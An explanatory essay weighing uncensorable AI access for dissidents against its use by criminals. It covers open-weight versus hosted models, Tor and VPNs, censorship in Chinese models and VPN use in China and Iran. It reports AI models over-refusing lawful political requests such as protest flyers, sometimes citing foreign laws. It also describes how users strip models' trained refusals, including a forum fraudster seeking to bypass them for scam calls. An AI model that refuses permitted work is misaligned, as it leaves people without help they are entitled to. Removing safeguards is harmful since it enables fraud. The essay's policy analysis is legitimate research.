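# Weighing uncensorable AI access for dissidents against its value to criminals

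## What is uncensorable AI access, and what has to be weighed?

Uncensorable AI access is the ability to use an AI model in a way that no government or company can block, monitor or restrict. People have it when they download a model and run it on their own machine, where they can also remove the training that makes it refuse some requests. Human rights groups want this access for people living under authoritarian governments. Criminals can use it just as well, so developers and governments have to decide how much weight to give each use.

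In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group that supports dissidents, imagines an activist alone at her laptop late at night who needs a plan for tomorrow's protest before dawn. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes a real fraudster, citing research by the security company Alice. This anonymous member of a cybercrime forum asked how to get past an AI model's refusals in order to make scam calls, and another member recommended software that removes them. If the activist and the fraudster downloaded the same model, it would help her plan the protest and help the fraudster write a script for the calls. The developer would see neither conversation and would have no way to serve the activist while refusing the fraudster.

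### Hosted models and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn a question into an answer. With a hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, the weights stay on a company's servers and users send their questions over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. "Open source" is a stricter term, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put their hacking skills only four to seven months behind those of the best closed models.

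The company that runs a hosted model can log what people ask, refuse to answer, ban accounts and hand data to the authorities. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) has examples of the first three. OpenAI's investigators read the conversations of a romance-scam operation, very likely in Cambodia, where at least one worker had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given "scammer" as an occupation. OpenAI banned the accounts. In another case, the model refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, though the user's later messages suggested that the campaign went ahead without the model's help.

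The same logs can end up with a government. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts between January and June 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 75 and disclosed data in response to 62. Anthropic, which makes Claude, received two in the second half of 2025 and provided data both times. OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it releases content to American authorities. These numbers are small for services with so many users, and they cover all kinds of investigation, so we can't tell from them how often a dissident's questions reached a hostile government. The disclosures do confirm that the companies hold readable conversations on their servers, where, as Gladstein points out, a spy or a corrupt employee might also get at them.

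Once a model's weights are published, its developer can no longer restrict access, monitor use or withdraw the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the usual methods for managing AI risk and found that many assume the developer has these controls. Websites that host models can delete them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, this deters casual users, but determined ones will find a copy elsewhere.

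Safeguards, meaning the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with harm, fare little better. Filters and monitoring run on the company's servers, so people who download the weights don't get them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can remove them, which once took real expertise and is now easy, as NPR reports. Tse and colleagues observe that one skilled team can strip a model of its safeguards and republish it for ordinary people to download. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a sturdier defence, since users cannot recover knowledge that the model never had. That may help against weapons, but it does little against fraud, which needs only the ability to write a plausible letter.

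### Unblockable, unobservable, unfiltered

Promoters of this kind of AI tend to sell several things as one. A 2024 talk by Baker-Taylor (2024), in *The Future of AI*, called for AI that is "private, uncensored, permissionless", and Unchained, a cryptocurrency podcast, described Venice, the chatbot company where she was an executive, as "private, uncensorable". Yet people reach Venice over the internet, which leaves a censor something to block. It helps to separate three properties:

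- Access is unblockable if nobody can stop a person from reaching the model.
- Access is unobservable if nobody else can see what the person asks, or ideally that she is using AI at all.
- Access is unfiltered if the model seldom refuses a request.

The first two come from research on circumvention tools, software that reaches blocked sites by hiding where traffic is going. Houmansadr, Riedl and colleagues (2012), in *IP over Voice-over-IP for censorship circumvention*, treat them as separate but related goals, because a censor who can recognise a tool's traffic can usually block it, and can punish the person using it. AI adds another observer, the company that runs the model, so users need privacy from that company as well as from the state.

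Real products combine these properties in different ways. Someone who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN may hide their use of it from the local network, but OpenAI can still read the questions, refuse them and close the account. An encrypted AI service is a hosted model set up so that the operator cannot read the user's questions, but it can still be blocked. Local use means running a model on one's own device with no connection to a provider. It is unobservable and, once the file is on the disk, unblockable, but the developer's refusals stay in place until somebody removes them. A state can also block the download site, and police who seize a laptop may find the model and any saved conversations on it.

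Which of these does each user need? It depends on the task, roughly like this:

| User and task | Unblockable | Unobservable | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activist planning a protest | Yes, if the state or provider shuts her out | Yes | Rarely |
| Activist drafting a public report | Yes, for the same reason | Hardly | No |
| Activist examining spyware on her phone | Yes, for the same reason | Yes | Sometimes |
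| Fraudster translating messages to victims | Useful after a ban | Yes, to avoid the ban | No |
| Criminal seeking malware or a bomb recipe | Useful after a ban | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary model has little reason to refuse to help plan a protest. The activist runs into refusals when her question looks like an attacker's, such as one about spyware, or when a developer under government pressure has trained its model to avoid the subject. On most days, she mainly needs access that nobody can cut off and conversations that nobody else can read.

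In the fraudster's row, refusals offer little protection. One ring that OpenAI caught posed as law firms and offered to recover money for fraud victims. OpenAI found that the ring's members used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets. Refusals are unlikely to catch this, because each message on its own looks like business correspondence. The ring lost its accounts because somebody could read the conversations. So a service that gave activists privacy and kept its refusals would still obstruct the bomb-maker but do little about the fraudster. With open weights, even this partial separation of activists from criminals fails, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals.

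Access also depends on hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible, and calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, needed at least $200,000 worth of processors to run locally. Small models could already run on a personal computer. But Gladstein concedes in the Journal of Democracy that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the AI assistants activists want, and an activist who rents a bigger machine depends on an operator again. Organised criminals may be able to afford the hardware more easily. The Cambodian romance scam was taking in thousands of dollars a day, if its members' messages are accurate.

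### How VPNs, Tor and onion services work

A VPN, or virtual private network, encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server elsewhere, which decrypts it and passes it on to the site she wants. Her internet provider can see that she is connected to the VPN server, but not where her traffic goes next. To the site, she appears to be wherever the server is. The company running the server can see both who she is connecting from and which site she visits, so she has to trust it. Censors block the known addresses of such relays, or use deep packet inspection, which searches network traffic for patterns that identify the tool. In 2012, Houmansadr and colleagues judged simple relays ineffective against states that inspect packets, and called the contest an arms race that nobody had won.

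Tor removes the need to trust a single operator. It is a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, and it grew out of research at the US Naval Research Laboratory. The Tor Project (2015), the non-profit that develops it, explains that a user's software encrypts a request for a web page three times and sends it to a first relay. That relay removes one layer of encryption, which reveals the next relay but not the website. The middle relay removes another layer and forwards the request to the last relay, which removes the third and contacts the website but cannot identify the user. Censors block the addresses of known relays, so Tor also has bridges, volunteer relays whose addresses it gives out selectively. Censors pose as ordinary users to collect those addresses too.

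Tor can also hide the location of a site from its visitors. Such a site is called an onion service, and people can reach it only through Tor. The Tor Project's *A short introduction to Tor* calls this protection responder anonymity. According to ARTICLE 19 (2021), a free-expression organisation, the visitor's software chooses a meeting place in the network and sends the service an encrypted message, through three relays, with the meeting place's address and a secret. The service decrypts the message and connects to the meeting place with the secret, which lets the two sides recognise each other. They can then exchange data without either learning where the other is. News organisations use onion services to receive documents from anonymous sources, and drug markets use them because the authorities have great difficulty shutting such sites down.

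The people who built Tor and VPNs faced a choice similar to the one AI developers face now, and there is a long record of what followed. In *Infrastructural power*, a study based on interviews with 26 members of the Tor community, Collier writes that online services usually deal with crime by designing the product to make abuse harder, policing their users, or cooperating with law enforcement. Tor's designers deliberately gave up all of these, partly so that nobody could put pressure on the people running the network. A developer who publishes a model's weights can still shape the model before release but gives up nearly every other option. Because unfiltered models have been around for only a few years, the record of Tor and VPNs offers more evidence of who uses a tool when nobody can be excluded, how much harm those users do, and how states react.

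### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

People defend both technologies in much the same way. A Tor relay operator told Collier that the network is like a knife lying on a table, and the developer of a program that removes models' refusals told NPR that AI models are tools, much like a search engine. The argument has some merit for a relay, which passes along data it did not create. Relay operators in Europe can also invoke "mere conduit" rules, which shield such services from liability for what their users do.

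That description fits a model poorly, because a model produces content. VPNs and Tor carry information between people, so whoever wants a scam script or a manifesto still has to write it or find someone who has. A model supplies the skill and does the work. In the Cambodian operation, an AI chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and handled the targets before passing them on. Activists gain in the same way. Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) estimates that designing and building a project now takes minutes or hours instead of weeks or months. The organisation trains activists to use AI, so its estimate may be too optimistic, but some speed-up is plausible. We can learn a good deal from the record of circumvention tools about the value and harm of connecting people in private, but much less about what happens when each of them also has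 a model to do the work.

Tor and a model on a laptop also differ in whether their users need a crowd for cover. Tor protects people by mixing them together, and Collier explains that a larger and more varied crowd hides each member better. A dissident on Tor therefore benefits from the presence of strangers, including some unpleasant ones. A model on her own laptop gives her the same privacy whether ten people have it or ten million, though a very rare program might look suspicious if her laptop were searched. This weakens one of the best arguments for giving everyone access.

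Tor also remains easier to control after release than a downloaded AI model. It depends on volunteers to keep relays running, and its developers can still change the design; some members of the community would happily drop onion services. Nobody can revise a model that is already on other people's disks, so evidence that states can block VPNs or Tor will understate how durable local AI is, at least once people have the files. Models also keep improving, so limited harm so far is weak evidence about the next release.

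### Marginal risk and uplift

Two terms help in estimating the harm accurately. Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. Marginal risk is how much a release increases expected harm, given what people could already do with other tools.

Suppose a beginner can open a locked front door in one attempt out of twenty, and in eight out of twenty after reading a certain lock-picking manual. The manual's uplift for that beginner is 35 percentage points; for a locksmith it is about zero. If a library adds the manual to its shelves when every bookshop in town already sells it cheaply, the marginal risk of the library's copy is tiny, because the burglars who want the manual already have it. Large uplift and small marginal risk can therefore go together, and people who argue about AI often misunderstand each other because one side cites uplift and the other cites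 marginal risk.

Marginal risk is a flawed guide because each new model is compared with the last one and looks acceptable beside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases. A developer also cannot close a model once it is open, though a closed model can still be opened later. Partly for that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open weights a shared international concern.

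The benefit deserves the same test, though advocates seldom apply it, of how much the activist gains beyond what she could get some other way. Gladstein writes in the Journal of Democracy that open weights are the only way for a dissident to use AI for research without leaking information. But the Human Rights Foundation itself already offers activists a cloud model whose operator, the foundation says, cannot read their messages. If such services work and a hostile state cannot block them, she can get much of the benefit without running a model on her own computer, though the services may themselves depend on open-weight models. If they fail, the case for local use is much stronger, and waiting for something better leaves people who need help this year without it.

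## What do activists use AI for, and what keeps them from ordinary chatbots?

Most of what the public knows about activists' use of AI comes from one organisation that promotes it, the Human Rights Foundation (HRF). Until January 2026, HRF mainly investigated how dictators use AI and funded people building open-source tools. Then OpenClaw became popular. It is a personal agent, a program that connects an AI model to someone's files, email and accounts so that the model can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Users choose the model, such as Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek. HRF decided that getting such agents to activists was the most effective thing it could do.

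HRF teamed up with Finite, a company, to run Agent Camps, which HRF describes as three-day courses where dissidents learn to set up their own agents. Finite's platform has a "private mode" that HRF says keeps users' questions from reaching any third party, and the two organisations have begun connecting agents to models they run locally. Gladstein writes in the Journal of Democracy that HRF equipped dozens of advocates with AI assistants over the past year, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia, Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. He writes that by talking to their agents, activists have built online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

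In January 2026, before the camps, HRF paired eight dissidents with open-source developers, and the teams built working tools in 28 hours. Most of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6* (2026). Claude Code relies on a hosted model, and HRF warned in the same issue that the provider may be able to see users' questions and files. So these activists got their results mostly with the kind of product that Gladstein calls "not an option" for them. This is decent evidence that AI is useful to activists, but weak evidence that they need it to be uncensorable. Apps intended for publication are also less sensitive than plans such as the route of an upcoming protest.

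People without access to AI can still benefit from software that someone else built with it. Bitchat is an app that passes encrypted messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth. Its developer built it by vibe coding, which means telling an AI model in plain language what a program should do and letting the model write the code. Before Uganda's election in January 2026, the opposition candidate Bobi Wine urged people to install Bitchat, and HRF reports that hundreds of thousands did. In Iran, use of the app more than tripled during that month's internet shutdown.

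Activists outside HRF's programme have used AI openly. In 2024 the exiled Belarusian opposition put forward an AI-generated parliamentary candidate that nobody could arrest, and Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated newsreaders so that reporters did not have to show their faces. Vietnam charged Le Trung Khoa, a journalist in Berlin, after he allegedly used AI to imitate the voices and faces of Communist Party officials for satire. The makers wanted the public to see this material, so it mattered little whether an AI company could read their prompts.

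Some groups with no connection to HRF's camps also want to rely less on big technology companies. In August 2026, human rights and data organisations launched the Technology Freedom Cooperative to help non-profits do this, protect evidence and develop their own capacity to work with language models. Hendrix (2026), in *'Technology Freedom Cooperative' To Build Infrastructure for Human Rights and Justice Groups*, interviewed two of its members, the Invisible Institute and HRDAG, a group that analyses data on human rights abuses. They worry about rising authoritarianism in the United States as well as abroad.

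Nobody has measured what any of this achieves. Gladstein says he watched advocates "dramatically scale their work", but he is judging his own organisation's training. We also learn little from a finished app unless we know whether prisoners' families use it. A fairer test would compare activists who got an assistant this year with similar activists who must wait until next year. HRF has dozens of trainees and is well placed to run it.

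### Blocks, country bans and bank cards

China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, as Pan and Xu note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. For its *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026), Voidly, which also makes privacy tools, analysed two weeks of public network tests from April 2026. In China, all 14 attempts to reach ChatGPT's website failed, as did all 14 for Gemini, while all 14 for Claude's website succeeded. These blocks are the report's only solid result. Voidly also reports interference with AI services in 4% to 8% of tests in Russia, but it found "interference" in Canada and Germany too, so many of these signals may be ordinary network faults. For many countries it had only one or two tests of each site.

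Even where a government has not blocked a chatbot, the American company that runs it may turn activists away. OpenAI bars users in China, Russia and Iran, and as of 2024 Google barred them from Gemini too. The US government can also cut off access. When The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* appeared in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 was unavailable outside the United States. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

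Early evidence suggests that country bans do little to stop determined users. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT in scientific papers. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish thousands of older abstracts from versions polished by ChatGPT, then ran it on about 340,000 preprints (papers posted before formal publication). They estimated that by August 2023, ChatGPT had helped with about 22% of abstracts from China, where OpenAI barred it, and 11% from countries where it was allowed.

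In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no serious rival, use did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries. The gap opened later, but before the general public in China could use Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major legal alternative. Chinese scientists may want more help with their English than others do, so Bao and colleagues also compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about two percentage points higher in the countries with bans.

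These estimates are based on word choice, and the classifier also flagged 2% to 4% of papers written before ChatGPT existed. Some researchers may have used another model that favors the same words. Even so, an effective ban would be unlikely to produce these numbers. The likely explanation is that, within months, people in barred countries could buy ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediaries. Buying access this way suits a scientist who wants a smoother abstract and doesn't much care who sees it. It also gets an activist past the block, but the stranger who sells her the account becomes one more person who may be able to watch her.

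By 2026, people in China can get ordinary help with writing or code from capable Chinese models, which largely solves the scientists' problem but not the activist's. HRF points out that anyone who uses GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, through Z.ai's website sends their data to servers in China, where the authorities can compel the company to hand it over.

Payment is a further obstacle. Gladstein writes that closed models generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people. ChatGPT has a free version, so this overstates the problem for chatbots, but it is more accurate for the agents he wants activists to have, which use far more computing power. Open-source agents can involve the same obstacle. Hermes, from Nous Research, can now buy services for its user through the payment company Stripe, but only if the user links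 a card or bank account. A card also connects an activist's legal name to an account she may want to keep anonymous.

Activists can also lose access when companies change their terms. In January 2026, Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude Code subscriptions inside other companies' apps. That cut off OpenCode, an agent that HRF funds and that had reported more than 650,000 active users. The damage was small because OpenAI soon offered OpenCode's users its own Codex instead, but that depended on a competitor wanting their business.

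Chat logs are another risk. Governments already ask OpenAI for the content of users' accounts and often get it. An agent gives them more to request, since it may have read the activist's email, contacts and files. Running the AI locally removes the company's copy, but the activist must then protect her own machine. HRF warned in January that a badly configured OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, could expose the entire computer it controls. For an activist without technical help, that may be a greater risk than a subpoena to a company in California.

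### Local AI in Iran's blackout

A model that runs on a laptop should be most valuable when the internet goes down, so Iran's shutdown during the protests of early 2026 should be the best test so far, but hardly any evidence has come out of it. AI-Radar's *Internet Blackout in Iran and Local Alternatives*, a short unsigned item apparently based on a single forum post, recommends two downloadable models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, after more than 400 hours of blackout. It names no user and describes no completed task, so it supports little more than the claim that somebody in Iran probably ran a local model.

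AI-Radar also reports that ChatGPT, Google and DeepSeek were among the few sites that people in Iran could still reach, but that ChatGPT drew complaints for not helping them get round the censorship. If that is right, the obstacle was ChatGPT's refusal to help rather than the blocked access that advocates of local AI usually have in mind. A product designer in Iran describes worse access in *Disconnected in Iran*. Web pages failed to load, GitHub and cloud services became unavailable, and few VPNs worked, and those only barely. Access may have differed between networks or from week to week.

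During a blackout, a local model can't send messages, and it can't locate the police because it has no information about events after its training. It can still translate, write code and explain how to set up a tool that the user already has. Translation may be the most dependable of these uses. TranslateGemma, a family of models that Google released in January 2026, handles 55 languages offline. Users have to download a model before they lose their connection. HRF published a lesson in January 2026 in which its technical lead teaches Win Ko Ko Aung, an exiled Burmese activist, to run a model on his own computer.

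Memory mostly determines which models a computer can run. Gemma 3 27B has 27 billion parameters, or weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Google also released a compressed version that uses about half a byte per parameter. The programmer Simon Willison lists that version at 14.1 gigabytes, the 12-billion-parameter model named in the Iranian account at 6.6, a 4-billion one at 2.6 and the smallest at half a gigabyte. The computer also needs memory for the conversation and other programs, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes can comfortably run the 12-billion model, and a phone can run the smaller ones.

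Heavy compression can make a model less capable. In an online discussion titled *counts world population*, someone who wanted a model in case of a long internet outage asked what would run on a MacBook Air with 16 gigabytes of memory. They were told that Qwen 3.6, with 35 billion parameters, would fit only if compressed to two bits per parameter, which would make it much worse. The Lurk Report quotes another forum user who warned that a slightly smaller Qwen model "falls far short of Sonnet", one of Anthropic's hosted models. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista Selles had found earlier models of this size good but not very productive, though newer ones impressed him.

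These are enthusiasts' impressions, not careful tests, but they fit Gladstein's view that phone-sized models are too weak for the agents he recommends. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones, though they don't fit on an activist's laptop.

### Do downloadable models speak freely about politics?

An activist who wants the most capable open-weight model will probably end up with a Chinese one. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that incites subversion or separatism. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. Asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the American models refused less than 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics,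 so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. But most of the models date from 2023, and the newest is from early 2025.

Some of the Chinese models' answers were worse than refusals. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this, but after a refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

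Companies that run chatbots in China must meet legal censorship standards, as Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. Downloading a model avoids any filters on the company's servers, but *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 censors its answers even on a user's own machine. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On forbidden subjects it skips this step and produces either a stock passage in praise of China or a flat refusal.

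The best evidence on requests for practical help comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests from an ordinary citizen for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government between versions. The table shows the share of English-language requests that each group of models refused.

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About a fictional place |
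|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | Under 1% |
| Two small open-weight models, one American and one Chinese | 37% | 22% | 22% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers set the same petition in China, it declined and suggested official channels. The Chinese models refused 60% of requests for help with collective action, compared with 33% of requests for help stating an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of complaint but removed posts that might bring people together. This is unfortunate for activists, who need private help most with organising.

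These results don't establish how a large Chinese model behaves on a private machine. Liu and colleagues could not separate what a model had learned from what a provider's filters added, and they counted blocks by the provider as refusals. The gap in refusals between China and elsewhere was 62 percentage points for the four Chinese models and 15 for the two small open-weight ones. The difference may mean that much of the censorship happens on servers, or it may only reflect that these two models are small and one is American. The researchers also didn't test requests about other authoritarian states, so the results don't show how Kimi would treat an activist planning a march in Minsk or Tehran.

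The language of the question also matters, in ways that are hard to predict. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1, an earlier model from Z.ai, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested refused outright less often in Chinese than in English but were much more likely to deflect. For instance, the models sent the user to official channels in 23% of political answers in Chinese, against 2% in English. A foreign reviewer who tests a model in English, or who counts only refusals, may therefore badly misjudge what a Chinese activist will get from it.

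When an agent fails, the cause can be even less clear. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent summarising research on DeepSeek's censorship stopped partway through with the message "An unknown error occurred". A user who sees that message can't tell whether censorship or a software fault caused it.

### Removing the censorship

Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its censorship, which hosted models don't allow. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a lighter method that adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights. In one test, a Qwen model had refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system. After the adjustment it gave a balanced answer, without swinging to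 anti-Chinese propaganda.

Such methods work on refusals, which are only part of the problem. *Refusal Steering* also includes examples of Chinese models that avoid a subject by leaving out information, changing the topic or repeating the official account. A model that never refuses can still do all of this, and it lacks any facts its developer left out of the training data.

A model's political refusals and its safety refusals can be hard to tell apart. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) lists subjects that a smaller version of R1 would not discuss, including national leaders, socialism and social stability, but also fraud, hacking and the manufacture of contraband. The common tools for stripping out refusals remove both kinds, so an activist who uses one to ask about Tiananmen also gets a model that will help with a scam. Retraining aimed only at political subjects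 could in principle remove just the political refusals. If done well, this would eliminate one of the better reasons for wanting an unfiltered model.

### Western models and the protest flyer

Western models rarely refuse to discuss politics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 tests based on Wikipedia articles about social issues, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, less often than GPT-4.1. These averages cover many harmless subjects, so they can hide refusals on a few forbidden ones.

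Models are more likely to refuse when someone asks for help with a protest. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models, eight of them American, for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places where people can criticise the government freely, such as Chile and Britain, and 34% about places that punish such criticism, such as Saudi Arabia and Thailand. They refused flyers more often than limericks.

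Claude Sonnet 4 made all five flyers that the researchers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused all five against Xi Jinping. Its stated reasons included that it could not make such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the king of Thailand, citing Thai lèse-majesté law, although the researcher was in Australia. DeepSeek-V3 similarly cited Saudi law.

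I doubt that many activists would welcome these refusals, even though some could be defended as concern for a user who might go to prison for handing out the flyer. Activists are far better judges of that risk than the model and have already decided to take it. The Oversight Board also cautions that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. Developers may have trained the models to avoid the subject, or the models may have learned the caution from text about these countries.

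The test was small and in English, and developers have since replaced most of these models. But Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models. American ones refused 23% of political requests about China and none about a foreign democracy. Both studies suggest that activists need models that refuse less, even for harmless work, and that activists facing the most repression get the most refusals.

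Activists do not necessarily need an unfiltered model. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers or limericks, while Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta publishes, refused 30% of those about repressive places. Whether a model will write a protest flyer evidently depends more on how its developer trained it than on whether its weights are public. A company that hosts a model could fix these refusals without giving up any of its defences against fraud or malware.

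### Propaganda that training leaves behind

A model may answer every political question and still repeat a government's version of events. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that examined Chinese state media in an open collection of text used to train language models. Several American models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed distinctive phrases from this state-coordinated material 3% to nearly 10% of the time, a sign that their training data included it. A government that fills the internet with its own account and removes others changes what every developer's model learns, without having to pressure any AI company.

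Russia's government has tried something similar, and in June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language published a test of how well models resist it. Its researchers asked 60 models 75 neutral, slanted or manipulative questions in three languages. The questions covered 14 Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that Russia was legitimately evacuating Ukrainian children from war zones (Desmarais, 2026, *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda*). The models could not search the web, so the scores reflect what is in their weights, which is all an activist has when she runs a model offline.

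Claude models scored highest, led by Claude Fable 5 at 95.2. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus followed, according to The Decoder. A Claude model also did the scoring, which might favour Claude models, although disinformation experts checked its judgement. All four models from the French company Mistral scored below 40%, and at least 12 of their answers referred to sanctioned outlets such as Russia Today. Mistral told reporters that it takes disinformation extremely seriously.

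Nemotron 3, an open-weight model, came close to the top in this test of resistance to Russian propaganda, so HRF's conclusion that open-weight models were among the weakest is too broad. An activist can avoid the problem by choosing her model well. The developer's nationality is a poor guide in this case, because a Chinese company's model did far better on Kremlin claims than those from a French company that many Europeans regard as their alternative to American AI.

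*These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that many models, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and open-weight models from Moonshot, did much worse when asked in Russian. Activists in Russia will mostly ask in Russian. During a shutdown they also couldn't check the answers against other sources, so it would be wise to save some trustworthy documents along with the model.

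## Who uses tools that get round censorship, and does it change what they think and do?

Most people who get round internet censorship are ordinary users rather than activists. They want Instagram, foreign television, video calls with relatives abroad or websites they need for work. Researchers have counted VPN users and asked them why they use VPNs. In one study, researchers gave hundreds of students a circumvention tool and tracked their use of it for 18 months. This research is the best available guide to what ordinary people would do with AI that nobody can block, though it is more useful on some questions than others.

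### How many people get round the blocks?

Estimates of the share of China's internet users who get round the blocks range from 3% to 30%. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) consider this range almost useless. The high figures are from 2015 and 2018, and the low one is from 2022. In *Evading the Locknet*, Batke and Edelson attribute the apparent fall to a crackdown on VPNs that began in 2017, and to better Chinese apps, which give people less reason to look abroad. But the fall may be smaller than it looks, because *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) cites a 2015 survey in which only about 5% of city residents said they got round the blocks. Estimates for the same year thus include both 5% and 30%, so much of the difference probably comes from how users were counted.

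Better evidence came from more than 100,000 documents leaked to journalists and researchers from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship and surveillance technology. The company had monitored internet traffic in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region in northwestern China, during a field test in 2022 and 2023. Batke and Edelson used its weekly reports on two of the region's three big internet providers from January to July 2023. On average, just over 4% of the traffic crossing the region's borders went to or came from a foreign country. The reports also tracked a list of foreign services, most of which China blocked, including Google, WhatsApp and Twitter. Together these services usually made up less than 1% of the foreign traffic.

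Geedge's reports don't include the number of VPN users, so Batke and Edelson estimated a minimum and a maximum. For the minimum, they started with Google, the listed service with the most visitors, which was reached from about 48,000 separate internet addresses a day. They doubled this to allow for the missing provider and rounded it up to 100,000 people, or 0.4% of the region's population. For the maximum, they assumed that all foreign traffic went through VPNs, which gives 4%. They concluded that the true figure was a low single-digit percentage, and that even if the rate elsewhere in China were two or three times as high, it would probably still be in single digits.

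Both limits are uncertain. Google's visitors received an average of 1.7 megabytes each, less than it takes to run a search, and Batke and Edelson suspect that most of these connections failed. Many of the 48,000 may therefore have had no working VPN. The maximum measures traffic rather than people. If a tenth of the population used a VPN for a tenth of what they did online, only 1% of traffic would go through VPNs, so 4% of traffic could come from well over 4% of people.

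Xinjiang is also an unusual place to measure this. The authorities there have severely punished people just for having WhatsApp on their phones, and many residents or their relatives have been in detention camps. A software engineer in Guangdong can use a VPN to share code with much less fear. Batke and Edelson reply that the blocking technology was much the same across China at the time, so a VPN was hard to get everywhere. A few percent is a reasonable guess for the whole country, but the leak doesn't rule out 10%.

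Use also varies widely between groups. When Chen and Yang surveyed students in Beijing in late 2015, 22% of those at an elite university already used a circumvention tool, compared with 3.4% at a slightly lower-ranked one. The users came from richer and politically better connected families. Foreigners who visit China are more likely to meet such people, which may be why so many believe everyone there has a VPN.

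In Iran, nearly everyone online does seem to have one. Payande (2026), in *The price of access*, gives a figure of about 82% of users, citing the e-commerce association of the Tehran Chamber of Commerce. Other surveys come close to it:

- In December 2024, the Iranian parliament's research centre asked 914 people what kind of VPN they used. As Tom's Guide's *80% of Iranians are using VPNs to access the internet* reports, 49.4% used a free one and 30.3% a paid one.
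- In June 2025, 78.6% of internet users told the Iranian Students Polling Agency that they used circumvention tools, according to Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026).
- In August 2025, the Tehran association itself reported more than 86%, according to TechRadar's *Nearly 90% of Iranians now use a VPN to bypass internet censorship*.
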